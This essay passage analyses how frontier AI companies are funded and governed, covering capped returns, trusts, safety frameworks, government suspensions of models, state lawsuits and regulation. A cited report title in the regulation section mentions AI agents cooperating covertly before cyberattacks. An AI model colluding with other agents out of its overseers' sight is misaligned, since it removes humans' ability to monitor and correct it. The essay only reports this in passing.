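It can borrow, as many nonprofit hospitals do, but lenders dislike this kind of risk. Let p be the chance that the borrower fails and repays nothing, r the average return the lender wants, and i the interest rate. The lender breaks even when

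(1 − p)(1 + i) = 1 + r

A lender who wants to earn 8% on average must charge 20% interest if the borrower has a one in ten chance of failing and repaying nothing, and 116% if the chance is one in two. A shareholder can accept a one in two chance of losing everything because success might multiply her money many times. A developer can borrow more cheaply by using data centres and chips as security for part of a loan. But interest falls due even while a developer is holding back a model for more tests, so one that relied on debt might find it harder to pause than one that relied on shareholders.

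A cap on returns is more promising. If an investment succeeds with probability q, and investors want an average return of r a year for T years, they need a cap of at least

(1 + r)^T / q

Investors who require 15% a year for ten years need an expected return of about four times their money. If a start-up has a one-in-ten chance of success, the cap on their returns would have to be about 40 times their investment. For a developer with even odds, a cap of eight times would be enough. At OpenAI's November valuation of $1.25 trillion, an eightfold cap would limit returns only once the company was worth about $10 trillion. Investors could still earn an excellent return, and the public would receive the gains beyond the cap if the company took over much of the economy.

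However, according to a Future of Life Institute (2026) comparison of company structures, OpenAI's leaders said they had to leave the capped-profit form to secure more investment. In 2025 the Japanese investor SoftBank led a funding round worth up to $40 billion, which could shrink to $20 billion if OpenAI did not restructure by the end of the year. Investors may have been paying in large part for the small chance of returns far above any cap.

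The same investors accepted a nonprofit that appoints the directors, and Anthropic's shareholders accepted a trust. The need to raise capital is therefore a fairly good reason not to cap investors' returns, but a weak reason not to limit their control.

Governments could also fund AI development. The Apollo programme cost about $260 billion in 2020 prices over more than a decade, so matching Google's spending would take an Apollo programme nearly every year. A rich country could afford that if it considered AI important enough. A public laboratory would answer to politicians instead of shareholders, but a government may want fewer restrictions than a company does. In 2026, for example, the Pentagon wanted fewer limits on Claude than Anthropic did.

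### Do careful companies raise standards or speed up the race?

The best evidence that a careful company can influence its rivals is the spread of written safety policies. Anthropic published its Responsible Scaling Policy in September 2023. OpenAI published a similar framework that December, and Google DeepMind did so in May 2024. That same month, 16 companies at a summit in Seoul promised to write one. California then required the largest developers to have such frameworks. All this probably would not have happened so soon if no developer had shown that it was practical.

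Written safety frameworks spread more easily among AI developers than firm commitments did. The Future of Life Institute found that some of the frameworks lack measurable thresholds, independent audits or a clear statement of who decides. Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta have all weakened or dropped pledges to pause on their own if their models became too dangerous, in some cases because a competitor might not pause. In April 2025, OpenAI allowed itself to relax its safeguards in response to a rival's release, ten months before Anthropic dropped its pledge.

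Evidence that careful companies speed up the race is more direct. Google had a capable chatbot before 2022 but had kept it from the public when OpenAI, which was controlled by a nonprofit, released ChatGPT. Reuters' *Inside The Google Executive Moves That Led To its Big AI Reshuffle* (2026) describes how the launch alarmed Google and co-founder Sergey Brin worked to motivate its staff, as he was doing again in 2026. This time Google was trying to catch up with Anthropic as well as OpenAI, and it gathered its AI leaders in California to develop its Gemini models faster.

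Some other company would probably have released a popular chatbot before long, so OpenAI isn't solely to blame for the race. But rivals can copy a safety policy without slowing down, whereas a better product forces them to respond. On this evidence, a careful developer does influence its rivals, but that influence favors safety less than the influence premise assumes.

The developers seem to recognise the problem. In 2026 Anthropic and OpenAI endorsed the option to slow or pause frontier development, and Hassabis said he would support a pause. All three made this conditional on rivals in several countries, including China, stopping at the same time under terms that everyone could verify. None offered to go first or specified what would start or end a pause.

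### The case for someone who can refuse

A developer makes many decisions that no law or contract settles, such as how long to test a model, whether staff may use it before testing ends, and how much computing power to devote to safety research. In the early-release example, the company stood to gain $20 billion by imposing an expected loss of $500 billion on the world. Outsiders could not have written a contract to prevent the early release because they did not know about the model, and a legislature could not have passed a rule in time. Only someone inside the company who had the information and the authority to give up the $20 billion could have stopped it.

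The directors of an ordinary company may put its mission ahead of profit, but shareholders can then replace them. Restricted governance gives that decision to people whom investors cannot remove, and it need not give them any say over prices or hiring.

### How far can regulation stand in?

An alternative is for the government to restrict releases by law. A trust at Anthropic cannot prevent a reckless release by xAI, but a law would bind both companies, so neither would lose customers to the other by obeying it.

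American officials showed in 2026 that they can act quickly. When Anthropic released its Fable 5 model in June, the Commerce Department used its export powers to order the model suspended within days, citing national security. OpenAI limited the first preview of GPT-5.6 to trusted partners at the government's request, so that officials could assess it, and launched it publicly on 9 July, according to *New Model Releases From OpenAI, SpaceXAI, and Meta* (Hiscott, Blair and Hendrycks, 2026). The government intervened regardless of the trust that oversees Anthropic and the nonprofit that oversees OpenAI.

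But these interventions concerned models that could help people break into computer systems, a danger the government already understood. *OpenAI Agents' Covert Cooperation Before Cyberattacks* (Hiscott, Blair and Hendrycks, 2026) reports that in August the White House announced a framework for evaluating frontier models and decided not to publish it, so outsiders cannot check what officials test for. A government that can halt a release for good reasons can also halt one to punish a company, as the Pentagon's designation of Anthropic showed.

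The states have concentrated on harm to users. In June, a coalition of 42 attorneys general began investigating OpenAI, and New York demanded documents about its advertising, use of health data, treatment of children and old people, and internal policies (Stan, 2026, *42 state AGs probe OpenAI days after IPO filing*). In October, eight attorneys general sued the company, claiming that ChatGPT harms minors. The states modelled the suit on New Mexico's consumer-protection case against Meta, according to *Leading the Future stumbles as pro-safety PACs gain ground* (Hashim and Irwin, 2026).

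Such cases may well make chatbots safer for teenagers. They work because the victims can be identified and existing laws plainly apply. But they come after the harm, which is too late if a catastrophe leaves no company to sue.

California's 2025 law on frontier AI is aimed at larger dangers. The biggest developers must publish a safety framework, follow it and report serious incidents. The maximum fine is $1 million per violation, while the company in the early-release example stood to gain $20 billion. A developer may rewrite its framework if it publishes and explains the change. So the law holds a company to its own rules, and how strict those are depends on who controls the company.

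The European Union can fine a developer up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover. At Anthropic's third-quarter rate of revenue, the maximum fine would be about $2 billion, only a tenth of the gain in the example. European officials can also restrict or withdraw a model, which is a stronger power than any fine, but they would first need to know that something was wrong with it.

Regulation may improve. At its first meeting in October, the federal government's Super Intelligence Force commissioned a report on AI risks in cybersecurity, biosecurity and the control of models, and ordered work on an incident-reporting system. But Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) describes the companies' voluntary system as eroding before governments have built a durable replacement. The companies' internal restraint matters most until that replacement exists.

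AI companies also influence the laws meant to restrain them. *Generative Influence* (Tanglis and O'Grady, 2026) found that more than a quarter of all federal lobbyists now work on AI issues, though not all of them for AI developers. Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, is a main donor to Leading the Future, a political fund that launched with over $100 million to discourage AI regulation. But the fund reported no new donations in the third quarter of 2026, and groups favouring safety rules had become a major force in the elections.

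The US Constitution protects lobbying, so the law can do little to stop a company from opposing good regulation, but the company's board can. A trust or nonprofit that controls the company could forbid it to oppose regulation that its mission plainly supports, which is close to what Joseph Heath asks of managers. Regulation and restricted governance complement each other in this respect, because a company whose directors answer only to investors is more likely to weaken the regulation that is meant to make restricted governance unnecessary.

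### If restraint only helps a rival

A company that holds back a model may simply lose its customers to a less careful competitor. How much this matters depends on how likely a rival is to step in and how much more dangerous the rival's model is.

In the early-release example, society loses $480 billion on average if the company releases its model. If the company waits and no rival releases one, society avoids that loss. If a rival releases an equally risky model, waiting makes no difference. Waiting makes things worse only if the rival's model is riskier. With a 50% chance that a rival steps in, the rival's model would need about a 2% risk of disaster, twice the company's own 1%, before waiting did more harm than good. With a 90% chance, a 1.1% risk would be enough.

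The objection that a rival would release a similar model anyway is strong when a developer is one of many with similar models, but weak when it is clearly ahead. Repeated delays could also make a careful company lose its place at the frontier and whatever good influence it has there. This gives its trustees a reason to block releases only for the worst risks, but it doesn't justify leaving the choice to investors, who would profit from a release whether or not a rival was about to do the same.

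### If the board answers to nobody

Directors whom shareholders cannot remove may be lazy, mistaken or self-important. A paper summarised by the trade publication Governance Intelligence compares OpenAI with Anthropic on this point. It argues that Anthropic's investors are less likely to suffer severe harm because they can ultimately override insulated directors, but that this power may make those directors less effective at pursuing safety.

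No board can avoid this trade-off completely, but some mistakes are easier to undo than others. Insulated directors may block a harmless product. The company then loses some profit and its users wait or go elsewhere, but the directors can reverse the decision later. Directors who answer to investors are more likely to approve the release of a dangerous model, which may be impossible to undo. They are also no more accountable than insulated directors to the people the model would harm.

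This supports giving an insulated board a narrow power to block company actions and requiring it to explain how it uses that power, but not giving it control of the whole company. OpenAI's agreement with California comes fairly close to this arrangement because it combines the safety committee's veto with regular state oversight. Anthropic's trustees would be easier to trust if someone outside the company could remove them for neglecting their task.

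### When an ordinary company is enough

An ordinary company needs no special restraint if it could pay for the worst harm it is likely to do and its victims could trace that harm to the company. Liability and insurance then give its owners a reason to be careful. Most firms that use AI are in this position. A company that sells translation software or schedules hospital appointments can do damage, but a court can put a price on it, and customers will notice if the product is bad.

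An ordinary legal form can be enough even for a company that could cause more harm than it could pay for, if a regulator can inspect the product before it reaches customers and block it. Drug companies and airlines are regulated this way, and their shareholders elect the directors as usual. The regulator has to understand the danger about as well as the company does, and its rules have to cover rivals too, including foreign ones if they sell to the same customers or could cause the same disaster.

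Frontier developers currently fail both tests. They may be able to cause harm far beyond their assets, they know much more about their models than any official does, and their legal obligations are mostly to keep promises that they can rewrite. Someone inside the company therefore needs the power to refuse a profitable risk and needs to learn about it in time. If governments build an inspectorate with the staff and powers to identify and block such risks, the case for a trust or a controlling nonprofit will become much weaker.

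Google could meet this standard without becoming a nonprofit. Most of its business is advertising, where ordinary law could handle the main harms. It could let an independent committee see the test results for its most capable models and delay their release, and leave shareholders their usual rights over everything else. DeepMind's leaders asked for much more than this before 2021.
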